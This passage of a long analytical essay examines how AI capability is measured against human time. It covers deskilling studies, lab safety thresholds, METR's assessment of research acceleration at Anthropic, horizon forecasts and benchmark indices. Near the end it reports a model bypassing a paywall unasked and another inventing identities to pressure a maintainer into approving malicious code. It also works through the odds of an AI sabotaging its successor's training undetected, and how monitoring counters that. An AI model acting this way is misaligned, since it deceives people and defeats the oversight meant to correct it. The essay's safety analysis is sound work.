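The count of time saved can even rise because people have lost skill. Suppose that after two years of delegating, the team's staff need five hours to do a task by hand that used to take four. The agent still fails on 20 of 100 tasks. In the last column, staff have also become worse at checking and miss five of the failures.

| | At the start | Slower by hand | Slower, and 5 failures missed |
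|---|---|---|---|
| Gross hours | 400 | 500 | 500 |
| Instructing | −50 | −50 | −50 |
| Checking | −100 | −100 | −100 |
| Redoing | −80 | −100 | −75 |
| Recorded net hours | 170 | 250 | 275 |
| Hours staff actually worked | 230 | 250 | 225 |

When staff become slower, the recorded saving rises from 170 hours to 250, although the agent is the same and the team now spends 20 more hours a month on the same 100 tasks. Measured against the original four hours per task, the saving has fallen to 150 hours.

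The 250-hour figure measures the team's dependence on the agent, because it is the extra work the team would face each month if the agent disappeared. The 150-hour figure is how much better off the team is than if it had never adopted the agent and had kept its skills. A manager who wants to know whether the agent was a good investment needs this figure, and can get it by keeping the four-hour baseline from before the agent arrived. But a fixed baseline doesn't reveal the team's loss of judgment. In the last column it gives a saving of 175 hours, slightly more than at the start, because missed failures again raise the recorded figure.

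A poor agent also looks more acceptable when staff are slower without AI. If a task takes five hours by hand, the team's break-even success rate falls from 37.5% to 30%. For someone who can't do the task at all, the time without AI is infinite, so any agent that occasionally succeeds seems to save unlimited time. Trials have the same weakness. If the developers who refuse to work without AI have also become slower by hand, including them in a trial would increase the measured speed-up.

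### Bainbridge's ironies

The argument that automation erodes the skills it depends on is much older than current AI. Bainbridge (1983) made it in *Ironies of Automation* about the operators of industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who usually has to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. By then something has probably gone wrong, so the operator needs more skill than usual but has had less practice. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level smoothly, with few adjustments. After a long period of only watching, the same person may overcorrect and make the process swing around the target.

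Knowledge also becomes harder to recall when people rarely use it. People build it mainly by doing things and seeing what happens, so classroom teaching is a poor substitute. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have.

Operators get little practice from watching. According to Bainbridge, even a highly motivated person can keep visual attention on a display for only about half an hour if almost nothing happens on it. Making operators write down the readings doesn't solve this, since people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* revisited the argument three decades later and concluded that the technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained.

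The team's agent fits this pattern. Staff stay in practice because they redo the 20 tasks it fails each month by hand. If its success rate rose from 80% to 98%, they would redo only two, probably the hardest. Bainbridge's final irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the most investment in operator training.

### Colonoscopy before and after AI

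The best-known evidence that experts lose skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for spotting polyps in late 2021. From then on, the date of an examination determined whether the AI was on. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years' experience. The study mainly compares examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without AI in the three months after it.

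| Period | AI during the examination | Examinations | Share in which the doctor found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Off | 795 | 28.4% |
| After | Off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After | On | 734 | 25.3% |

The detection rate in examinations without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after adjustment for patients' age, sex and reasons for the examination.

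If the fall was real deskilling, it would inflate the measured benefit of AI, as it does for the team. A trial that started after AI was introduced would compare 25.3% with AI to 22.4% without it, and would measure a gain of 2.9 points. But doctors using AI did 3.1 points worse than doctors did before it was introduced, although that difference could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that deskilling may explain some of the benefit found in randomised trials.

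But a comparison of two periods can't show that AI caused the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on January 1, 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or busier doctors may have searched less carefully. The study has no data on how long they spent searching. Either explanation would also lower the detection rate in examinations with AI, which was below the earlier rate. Rates fell most at the centres where they had initially been highest, as they would if those high rates had been partly luck. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed.

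Three months is also a short time for the doctors to lose a skill they had built up over decades. They may instead have become used to waiting for the AI's markers and searched less actively when it was off. That would still be bad for patients, but a habit is probably easier to fix than a lost skill.

A Norwegian trial tested what happens once the AI is gone. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

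| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing the AI than before getting it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may be temporary, since the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days. But their trial doesn't rule out a lasting loss. For experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. The less experienced doctors had about 17 months more practice by the last phase, which could have hidden some loss. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. The evidence that AI makes experienced doctors lose skill is therefore still weak.

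### Learning a programming library with AI

Researchers can study beginners more rigorously because they can choose at random who learns with AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes for two tasks using Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Most had coded for at least seven years, but none had used Trio. Half could use an AI assistant capable of writing the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

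The AI group took about 23 minutes on average and the other group about 25, a difference that was not statistically significant. Four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second task, so the time limit may have hidden some of the time AI saved. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, reports average quiz scores of 50% with AI and 67% without.

The gap was largest on questions about debugging, a skill people need to check an AI's code. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one in the AI group, and had to work out the cause of each. Shen and Tamkin think this is probably how the group without AI learned more.

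Screen recordings showed six ways of using the assistant:

| Style of AI use | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with questions, then delegated everything | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had the AI fix or check the code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
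| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had the AI write code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The first style was four and a half minutes faster than asking follow-up questions about the code, so a manager who counted only minutes would prefer it. But the two people who asked follow-up questions scored more than twice as high. These groups are tiny, and people chose their own style, so those who asked good questions may have been better at learning to begin with. Only access to AI was assigned at random, so the experiment supports only the overall difference between having AI and not having it.

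The experiment lasted about an hour, and nobody needed Trio for their job. Someone who has to maintain the code next month has more reason to understand it. But the assistant was a chatbot based on GPT-4o, and Shen and Tamkin expect agents that do more of the work to reduce learning further.

### What people can do after the AI is taken away

A 2026 experiment by the economist David Autor and colleagues followed professionals for much longer. It randomly assigned AI access among 133 patent lawyers at 11 American firms for three months, according to the newsletter The Signal. The trial's registration, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, specifies that two raters would score each test task without knowing who had used AI. After 90 days, AI improved the quality of drafting by 0.38 standard deviations, enough to lift an average lawyer above about 65% of colleagues without it. On a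 later task that everyone did without AI, the lawyers who had been using it still did better by 0.32 standard deviations.

So these lawyers gained skill on average, but the gain was concentrated among seniors. Juniors showed none on average, even though AI had improved their assisted drafts more than seniors', as *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026) notes. A firm that judged its juniors by those drafts would have thought they were learning the most. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, adds that juniors who had AI were more likely than those without it to get either good or poor results when working unaided. Autor and colleagues interpret this as AI speeding up learning for some juniors and replacing it for others.

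In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026), 124 adults solved logic puzzles before, during and after a 20-minute phase in which some could buy hints from a simulated AI. In the final phase, people who had been offered cheap hints were as accurate as those who had never had AI, but took 112 seconds per puzzle instead of 92. This is 21% longer, close to the 25% assumed for the team. All groups had improved since the start, so the people with cheap hints seem to have learned less rather than forgotten anything, though the evidence that they improved less overall is weak.

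*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) found that people did worse on their own after only 10 to 15 minutes of working with AI. In the second experiment, 585 people worked on fractions, some with an AI that was then removed without warning. Those who had had the AI solved 71% of the remaining problems, compared with 77% for the others. Among those with the AI, people who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65%, and people who had asked for hints solved 76%. People don't forget how to do fractions in 15 minutes, and participants' pay didn't depend on how many problems they solved. The drop therefore probably reflects reduced effort more than lost skill, though a worker who gives up sooner without AI is also less useful when the AI fails.

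### Can AI teach, and can some skills safely lapse?

AI can leave people more skilled. Yao describes a call centre where staff who had used an AI assistant were still faster during its outages than before they got it. *Artificial Intelligence and Human Legal Reasoning*, by Bednar, Cleveland, Erbsen and Schwarcz, found that upper-level law students at the University of Minnesota who used AI to summarise legal sources later did better on a related task without it. The study also found that using AI to revise memos improved the weak ones but made the strong ones worse.

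How people use the AI seems to matter more than whether they use it. In a school experiment that Yao cites, access to a standard ChatGPT interface raised marks in mathematics practice by 48% but lowered marks on exams without AI by 17%. A version that gave hints avoided the loss. But restricting help isn't always better. In an experiment in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), unrestricted AI tutoring raised unaided exam results by 0.34 standard deviations, while restricted access had no statistically significant effect. A team's hours saved would look much the same whether its juniors asked for explanations or pasted in answers.

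Some skills can also lapse without much harm. Few accountants need to do long division, and Shen and Tamkin expect remembering the exact syntax of a programming language to matter less as AI writes more code. In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may be reallocating their skills. If AI reliably spots polyps, a doctor can concentrate on exposing the whole bowel wall and deciding what to do about a finding. In a reply, Budzyń and two co-authors describe their study as hypothesis-generating.

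Letting a skill lapse is worthwhile only if the person and the AI together do better than the person did before, and continue to do so on the cases that matter most. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre put the case for not worrying about lost skills as "who cares if more cancer is identified". But in Poland, doctors with AI did not find more than they used to without it, and in Norway, AI helped only the less experienced doctors.

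Most of these studies are too short to show what happens over a career, and a loss measured minutes after people lose access to the AI may not last. Yao's own study followed 10,419 users of the programming contest site Codeforces from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice looked more AI-assisted, with more problems solved at the first attempt and fewer quick corrections, improved slightly less. A difference of one standard deviation went with about 6% less improvement. Yao found no significant association among users who also took part in elite contests that ban AI. But Yao could not observe AI use directly, and the shift in practice did not coincide clearly with the release of either GitHub Copilot or ChatGPT.

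### When lost skill becomes a safety problem

If the team's agent is unavailable for a week, 25 tasks take 125 hours by hand instead of 100. For a team that writes reports, the 25 extra hours are a nuisance, but most of the work can wait. Lost skill threatens safety when someone has to act without the AI or overrule it, and a delay or mistake would cause serious harm.

Outages are dangerous where work can't stop. Bainbridge's straightforward solution for a failing process is to shut it down automatically if that is simple and cheap, but an aircraft in flight has to stay under control. A hospital can postpone a routine colonoscopy until the AI is running again, but not an emergency diagnosis. Someone has to be able to make that diagnosis quickly enough without the AI.

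Rare failures are a problem even when the AI is always available, because ordinary work gives people no practice in handling them. Bainbridge suggests letting operators control the process by hand briefly during each shift, or training them on simulators. Since nobody can simulate an unknown fault, the training has to teach general strategies as well as particular responses. Operators still need skill when they have written procedures, because the procedures can't cover every case and the operators have to fill the gaps.

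Failures of human oversight are harder to notice. Requiring a person to approve everything an agent does protects nobody unless that person can recognise a serious error. The debugging scores in Shen and Tamkin's experiment suggest that people who learn with AI may be worst at this. *When AI performs, what remains?* describes an evaluation in which trust in agents grew more with use among less skilled workers than among others. Automatic tests and delays before deletion can make up for some lost judgment, but they don't help with errors that only an expert would recognise.

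The loss among beginners could take longest to notice and repair. Many current reviewers learned to do the work by hand, and an organisation can rely on them for years without training successors. *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) draws on interviews with junior software developers. In 12 of 13 accounts, they no longer ask senior colleagues how to write code, because AI answers those questions. This saves the seniors time but removes one way for them to notice what a junior doesn't understand.

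Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals measure performance separately with and without AI, and schedule regular practice with it switched off. The team could do the same by choosing five tasks at random each month for staff to do by hand. This would take 8.5 hours more than doing them with the agent, which requires an average of 2.3 hours of human time per task. The extra time is less than half the 20 hours a month the team lost when its staff slowed down. Nobody knows whether five tasks would be enough to keep staff in practice, but timing them would reveal a slowdown. To test judgment, the team could plant 20 known errors in the agent's results over a year, count how many its checkers catch, and remove the rest before anyone uses the work. With so few errors, only a large drop from one year to the next, such as from 19 caught to 12, would be clear evidence of a decline.

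## Using human time to judge dangerous capabilities

AI companies compare their models with human labour mainly when they judge the danger of automated AI research. Their thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks describe what a model would let someone do, not how long the work would take a person. Hours are a poor unit for those dangers. A short task-length horizon can help show that a system is too weak for a long and complicated project. But the horizon can greatly understate the danger when an attacker runs many copies of a system, and overstate it when a plan has to work the first time.

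### What the safety thresholds compare

A safety framework is a company's policy on which capabilities would be dangerous and which safeguards they require. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July 8, has a threshold for automated research and development, which Anthropic assesses only for AI research for now. Models cross it if they could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which the policy defines as within a factor of five. They also cross it if AI progress reaches double the pace Anthropic would expect without much help from AI, and double the fastest pace it has seen over at least three generations of models, provided that automation plausibly explains much of the increase.

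OpenAI describes its highest cybersecurity level, Critical, differently. It first placed a model at this level in September 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says that the model, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

| Threshold | Test |
|---|---|
| Anthropic: AI research, by substitution | Could models replace the whole research staff at a competitive cost? |
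| Anthropic: AI research, by acceleration | Is AI progress twice as fast, plausibly because of automation? |
| Anthropic: known chemical or biological weapons | Would the model significantly help people with basic technical training? |
| Anthropic: novel chemical or biological weapons | Could it stand in for one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists? |
| OpenAI: Critical cybersecurity | Can it find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance? |

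Only the tests for AI research refer to the labour of a whole staff or to a speed-up. Google used a similar standard when it reported that AI had not significantly accelerated its AI research from end to end. OpenAI describes its public goals for automated research as jobs. By March 2028, it aims to follow its research intern with an automated researcher that would set its own research questions (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*). OpenAI was rewriting its safety framework in August (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

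Anthropic once used human time more directly, testing autonomy against a benchmark of tasks that take an expert two to eight hours, according to its policy's change log (Anthropic, 2026). The best models now have a horizon of about 40 hours, so most of them would pass such a test. In April 2026 Anthropic also clarified that doubling the rate of progress refers to AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity.

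For weapons, a baseline of human time leaves out most of what matters. It counts the two minutes a specialist might need to answer a question that has stopped an amateur for months, but not the specialist's twenty years of training.

Researchers could measure this kind of help directly by randomly giving novices either an AI system or ordinary reference material, then testing both groups on harmless laboratory work. Even then, the time saved could mislead. Suppose 5 of 100 novices finish without AI, in 20 days on average, and 15 of 100 finish with it, in 25 days. The average would rise because the extra finishers were slower people who would otherwise have failed, so the AI would seem to slow people down even though it tripled the number who succeeded. The share who succeed is much more relevant to the danger than the time they take.

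### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines the question behind Anthropic's acceleration test. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. Brinsa adds in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that METR saw the scores of unreleased models but did not ask to try them.

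METR's main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined benchmark score that Naam converted into a horizon. METR compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025. It used the date on which most employees could use a model to place unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that the public models alone would also fit a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. Adding recent internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9.

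| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index, other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not be a surprise |

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa reports that the wider range comes from different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, most of which fit the data about equally well. The index also covers only well-specified tasks, and Anthropic's models are nearing the top of many of its benchmarks.

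METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and that other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now try far more ideas. METR found that AI working alone could not yet add a great deal to the steps of model training that matter most, although some researchers saw early hints that this was changing.

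Readers cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers move faster. The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures and details of possible bottlenecks. METR kept control of its own conclusions, so the public estimate is best understood as the judgment of informed outsiders, supported by a benchmark analysis that would be fairly weak on its own.

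That judgment is too imprecise for a threshold of exactly two. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. Brinsa reports that the private version of the same document put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one indicator in the document. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

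Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, interprets METR's findings as showing that Anthropic has crossed the threshold. Cotra did not work on the assessment or see the redacted evidence. In its securities filing, Anthropic said more cautiously that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra could well be right, but the policy uses the fastest sustained pace of earlier progress as its baseline, while METR used the pace over one nineteen-month period, which may have been slow for Anthropic. If the fastest sustained pace was 20% higher than the one METR used, an acceleration of 1.9 falls to about 1.6.

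### Why staff speed and AI progress differ

According to Brinsa, Anthropic's staff estimated in informal Slack polls that the company's best internal model had sped up their work about 12-fold by October. METR gave the polls little weight. But a 12-fold speedup in staff's work is compatible with a 2-fold speedup in AI progress, because researchers' time is only one of the things that determine how fast AI improves.

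In an example from Anthropic's policy, computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain. If computing power still only triples, algorithms have to improve 27-fold, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3) in one.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra uses a simple economic model, called Cobb-Douglas, in which labour and computing power for experiments matter equally:

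pace of algorithmic progress = √(research labour × computing power for experiments)

Here every quantity is a multiple of its normal level. If computing power for experiments stays at that level, labour has to become nine times as productive to triple the pace. The same two steps convert other speed-ups:

| Speed-up of all research work | Pace of algorithmic progress | Pace of AI progress overall |
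|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |
| 4 times | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| 9 times | 3 times | 2 times |
| 12 times | 3.5 times | 2.2 times |

Cotra estimates that doubling the rate of progress takes a speed-up of four to nine times, and perhaps ten after several months, because each further improvement is harder to find. This is close to what the staff reported. But the polls asked about speed, and METR's earlier survey of technical workers found that gains in speed are larger than gains in value. If the true figure were 6 rather than 12, overall progress would be 1.7 times as fast, so the agreement only weakly supports either number.

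The result also depends on using a square root. If computing power strictly limited experiments, even researchers who worked instantly could not double the pace, and if computing power mattered less, a smaller speed-up would be enough to double it.

Other attempts to infer research speed from staff work have reached different conclusions. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a precise definition of "serial labour acceleration". AI gives a fourfold acceleration if a company would value it as much as having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour, including in meetings. According to the post, Anthropic's models were very unlikely to be this useful at the time. In July, METR researcher Kwa (2026) calculated that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output, based on Anthropic's report that its staff merged eight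 times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. The calculation assumed that the code was as good and as concise as before. Others at METR disagreed with Kwa.

Even if Kwa is right, doubling output would speed up AI progress by only about a fifth on Cotra's model. This is why METR looked at capabilities as well as staff time. A company that tracked only staff time could think it had crossed the threshold long before it had. Capability scores, by contrast, show an acceleration late, only after the faster research has produced better models. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it recommended reporting evidence that would show a change earlier.

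### Extending the horizon to months and years

Forecasters extrapolate the horizon trend to estimate when AI could do a month or a year of research work on its own. They start with the latest horizon, count the doublings needed to reach the target, and multiply by the doubling time. From a horizon of 40 hours, it takes 2.1 doublings to reach a working month, 5.6 to reach a working year, and 9.0 to reach ten working years.

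Forecasters have little evidence on whether the doubling time will stay the same. With a first doubling that takes 3.6 months, as in the November 2026 trend, three simple assumptions give these waiting times:

| Each further doubling takes | Months until one month of work | Months until one year | Months until ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% less time than the one before | 7 | 13 | 16 |
| The same time | 7 | 20 | 32 |
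| 20% more time than the one before | 8 | 32 | 74 |

The three curves would be almost impossible to tell apart for several months. On the first, the horizon becomes infinite after 18 months. In a note for METR, one of the horizon paper's main authors sees a good argument for an infinite horizon, since an AI that could do everything people can do would have no longest task. The author also points out that in one well-known forecasting model, changing a single number for how the growth speeds up can move the predicted arrival of fully automated coding from 2028 to 2050.

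Past forecasts have mostly underestimated how fast time horizons would grow. METR's original trend implied one-month horizons in 2030, while the steady row of the table now implies mid-2027. In January 2026, Cotra predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would stay below about 40 hours, but it had reached roughly 40 by November. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing budgets, but the November measurements show no slowdown yet.

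The meaning of a very long horizon is also unclear. METR's tasks are self-contained, whereas most projects that last for months require people to work together. A three-year horizon might mean that an AI can do a person's job with no help, or that it can do the job only with the feedback a manager normally gives. The tasks don't distinguish the two, because none involves repeated exchanges with a person.

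Forecasts based on research speed also need an assumption about growth. Cotra argues that if each generation of AI speeds up work on the next, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) within a year. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in that time. But Anthropic redacted the details of possible bottlenecks, so outsiders can't judge how hard METR looked or what it found.

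Informed people still draw very different conclusions. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) interviewed two forecasters about the chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Ege Erdil put it at about 20%, and Daniel Kokotajlo at more than 50%. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

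### When the horizon understates the danger

An attacker can benefit from a success rate that would be of little use to an employer. The team that reported 400 hours saved would gain only 10 hours if its agent completed 40 of its 100 tasks, because staff would have to check every result and redo the failures. An attacker with an equally reliable agent would get into 40 of 100 computer systems. The attacker would lose little from the failed attempts and would hardly need to check the successful ones.

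Retrying makes even very low success rates dangerous. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance, 45 attempts give a 90% chance of at least one success. An attacker would therefore care about the 5% horizon, which on a curve of ordinary steepness (b = 0.6) is 30 times as long as the 50% horizon. For a model with a 40-hour horizon, that is 1,200 hours, or about seven months of human work. Nobody has measured the curve that far out, and repeated attempts at one task tend to fail in the same way. Attempts are closer to independent if the attacker switches to a different target each time.

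The horizon also doesn't account for how many copies are running. A thousand separate one-hour problems are still a one-hour task under METR's definition. Looking for a weak point in each of a thousand organisations is this kind of work, and an attacker with enough computing power can do all of it at once. OpenAI's description of Critical capability includes the number of systems at risk, which no horizon measures. The agents that broke into Hugging Face also worked as a group.

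If an intrusion would take a skilled person 40 hours, defenders have most of a week to notice it. An agent that works ten times as fast would need four hours, so it could start after the staff go home and finish before midnight.

A time horizon is the same whether a run costs one dollar or ten thousand. In August, OpenAI's median researcher used more than $600 worth of computing a day on agents, and the heaviest users more than $7,000, according to Kahn. A criminal group that expects a large ransom could afford even $7,000 a day. Anthropic's substitution test is better in this respect because it includes cost.

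Some harmful actions are also too short for a model's time horizon to matter. Deleting a database takes seconds, and so does sending someone a stolen password. A model with a one-minute horizon could do either if it had the necessary access.

### When it overstates the danger

Real targets are messier than test tasks. OpenAI's agents finished fewer than half of two-to-four-hour tasks without help in October, and an attacker's agent would face similar obstacles in a network it had never seen and have nobody to ask. Human effort doesn't always predict difficulty even in software. According to METR's note, OpenAI found no correlation between price and a model's success on a set of freelance programming jobs, although price should roughly reflect the hours of work.

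Work that depends on judgment is another obstacle. Models designed evaluations for Kinniment and colleagues, but none were useful, and a plan to automate AI research would require many similar judgments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted by Newsroom America, was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks.

AI is much further behind at physical work. METR's note gives Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. Anthropic's weapons thresholds cover obtaining and deploying a weapon as well as designing it, and those steps need materials, equipment and physical work. People can do the physical work, however, so a short physical horizon is reassuring only about a system acting alone.

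Organisations have bottlenecks too. An experiment that AI sets up in an afternoon may still have to wait for a training run, as Brinsa notes, and ten quick experiments may produce nothing worth keeping. The same limit explains why making researchers nine times faster only doubles progress.

A plan that must go unnoticed needs near-perfect reliability. Suppose an AI tries to sabotage the training of its successor in 20 steps, each with a 95% chance of going undetected. It would have a 36% chance of completing them all undetected, and one detection could end its access permanently. The horizon at 99% reliability is therefore more relevant here than the horizon at 50%. On the same curve, a 40-hour horizon at 50% corresponds to about 12 minutes at 99%, though that figure is as speculative as the 1,200 hours at 5%.

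The same model can therefore look two hundred times weaker or thirty times stronger than its published horizon suggests, depending on how much a failed attempt sets the attacker back. Defenders can influence this by noticing failed attempts and cutting off access, so that the attacker can no longer count on one success in 45 tries. But such monitoring is expensive. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new system uses about 20% extra computing.

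### Ability and inclination

Two systems with the same horizon can behave very differently when a shortcut is available. Bot Mutiny lists two incidents that Anthropic disclosed. During an internal statistics project, Claude bypassed a paywall to collect vote counts from the state of Georgia, although nobody had asked it to. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI, Claude Mythos 5 invented identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. The institute has found no evidence of real-world harm.

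Neither incident depends mainly on how long a task the model can complete. Capability tests can show that a model could do such things, but finding out how often it does them requires observing its behaviour. Anthropic's policy therefore calls for evidence about a model's propensity to deceive or sabotage, alongside capability tests and monitoring, once the risk becomes hard to rule out.

### What a rough trend can still do

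The case for using the horizon anyway is that it gives an early warning that people outside the field can understand. The METR author considers the slope of the trend more important than any single measurement. In March 2025, the horizon was 50 minutes and doubling every seven months, which implied that models would manage week-long tasks by about June 2028. They did so about nineteen months earlier. Predicting a capability too late is worse for safety than predicting it too early, but a government that had started preparing in 2025 would still have been better off than one that waited for a dangerous model to appear.

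A short horizon can also help rule out a danger that requires a long chain of work. METR reasoned similarly in its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. It found the report's evidence inadequate, partly because of the staff survey, but still agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR based this on its own evaluations and on the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. It was very unlikely that a model with a horizon of about 12 hours could replace a large research team for months.

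This reasoning has limits. In the same review, METR criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate research before fully automating it. A low test result is also reassuring only if the testers got the model's best performance, using the techniques an attacker would use. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its evaluations had left out basic ones, such as letting a model make several attempts and keeping the best.

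Ruling out danger also gets harder as models improve. When Anthropic concluded in February 2026 that Opus 4.6 had not crossed its research threshold, it said that confident conclusions were becoming harder to reach and required more subjective judgment than it would like. The best models' time horizons have more than tripled since then. Anyone arguing that a model is too weak for a particular attack would now have to test it on the steps of that attack, giving it many attempts and the best available tools.

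## Choosing a measure other than human time

Most alternatives to hours of human work correct one fault in a time horizon or in a count of hours saved. Some don't use human time at all. Others count the hours people spend on the AI's work, which a company can log instead of guessing. All of them have a drawback, usually that they lack the plain meaning that made hours popular.

### Ability scores without a unit of time

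Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the combined benchmark score that Naam converted into horizons. Epoch AI calculates it through item response theory, the exam method that Nguyen and Fithian applied to METR's tasks. Each model gets an ability C, and each benchmark gets a difficulty D and a steepness a:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

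A computer looks for the values that best fit all the known scores at once. Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a steepness of 0.1. A model with an ability of 150 should score 50% on it, one at 160 should score 73%, and one at 170 should score 88%. On a harder benchmark with a difficulty of 170, the model at 150 should score 12%. Two models that were never run on the same benchmark can therefore get comparable ability scores, as long as other models were run on both benchmarks.

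The index avoids the weakest part of METR's method, the human times. It also copes better with saturation, because newer benchmarks can take over when models start to get everything right on the old ones. It covers more kinds of work than METR's software tasks.

Epoch AI gives GPT-5 Pro, from October 2025, a score of about 150, and GPT-5.5 Pro, from April 2026, about 161. Kimi K2.7 Code, a Chinese model from June 2026 with downloadable weights, also scores about 150, so it reached GPT-5 Pro's level eight months later. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* cites an Epoch AI trend in which the best models' scores rise by 16.6 points a year. At that rate, the 11 points between the two OpenAI models equal about eight months of progress. Converting points to months helps interpret a gap, but a manager still can't tell from it whether either model could prepare a tax return.

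*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* describes this as a trade-off. Epoch AI can combine many benchmarks because it does not tie ability to anything outside the tests, but the resulting index is harder to interpret. A time horizon is also an ability score, but its scale is tied to human time, much as the Lexile system ties a pupil's reading test result to the difficulty of texts.

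The size of a point on the ECI is a convention. GPT-5 scored 2.7 on an early version of the scale and 150 on the current one, so a model at 165 is not 10% more capable than a model at 150. The gaps between models also depend on assuming that scores on every benchmark follow the same S-shaped curve. A different curve would leave the ranking almost unchanged but could widen some gaps and narrow others. People also write new benchmarks to distinguish between the models available at the time, so a change in what they choose to test can look like a change in the pace of AI progress.

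The index therefore shows which model is ahead more reliably than how far ahead it is. Like the horizon, it covers little work that is loosely specified or that a program can't score, because most benchmarks leave such work out.

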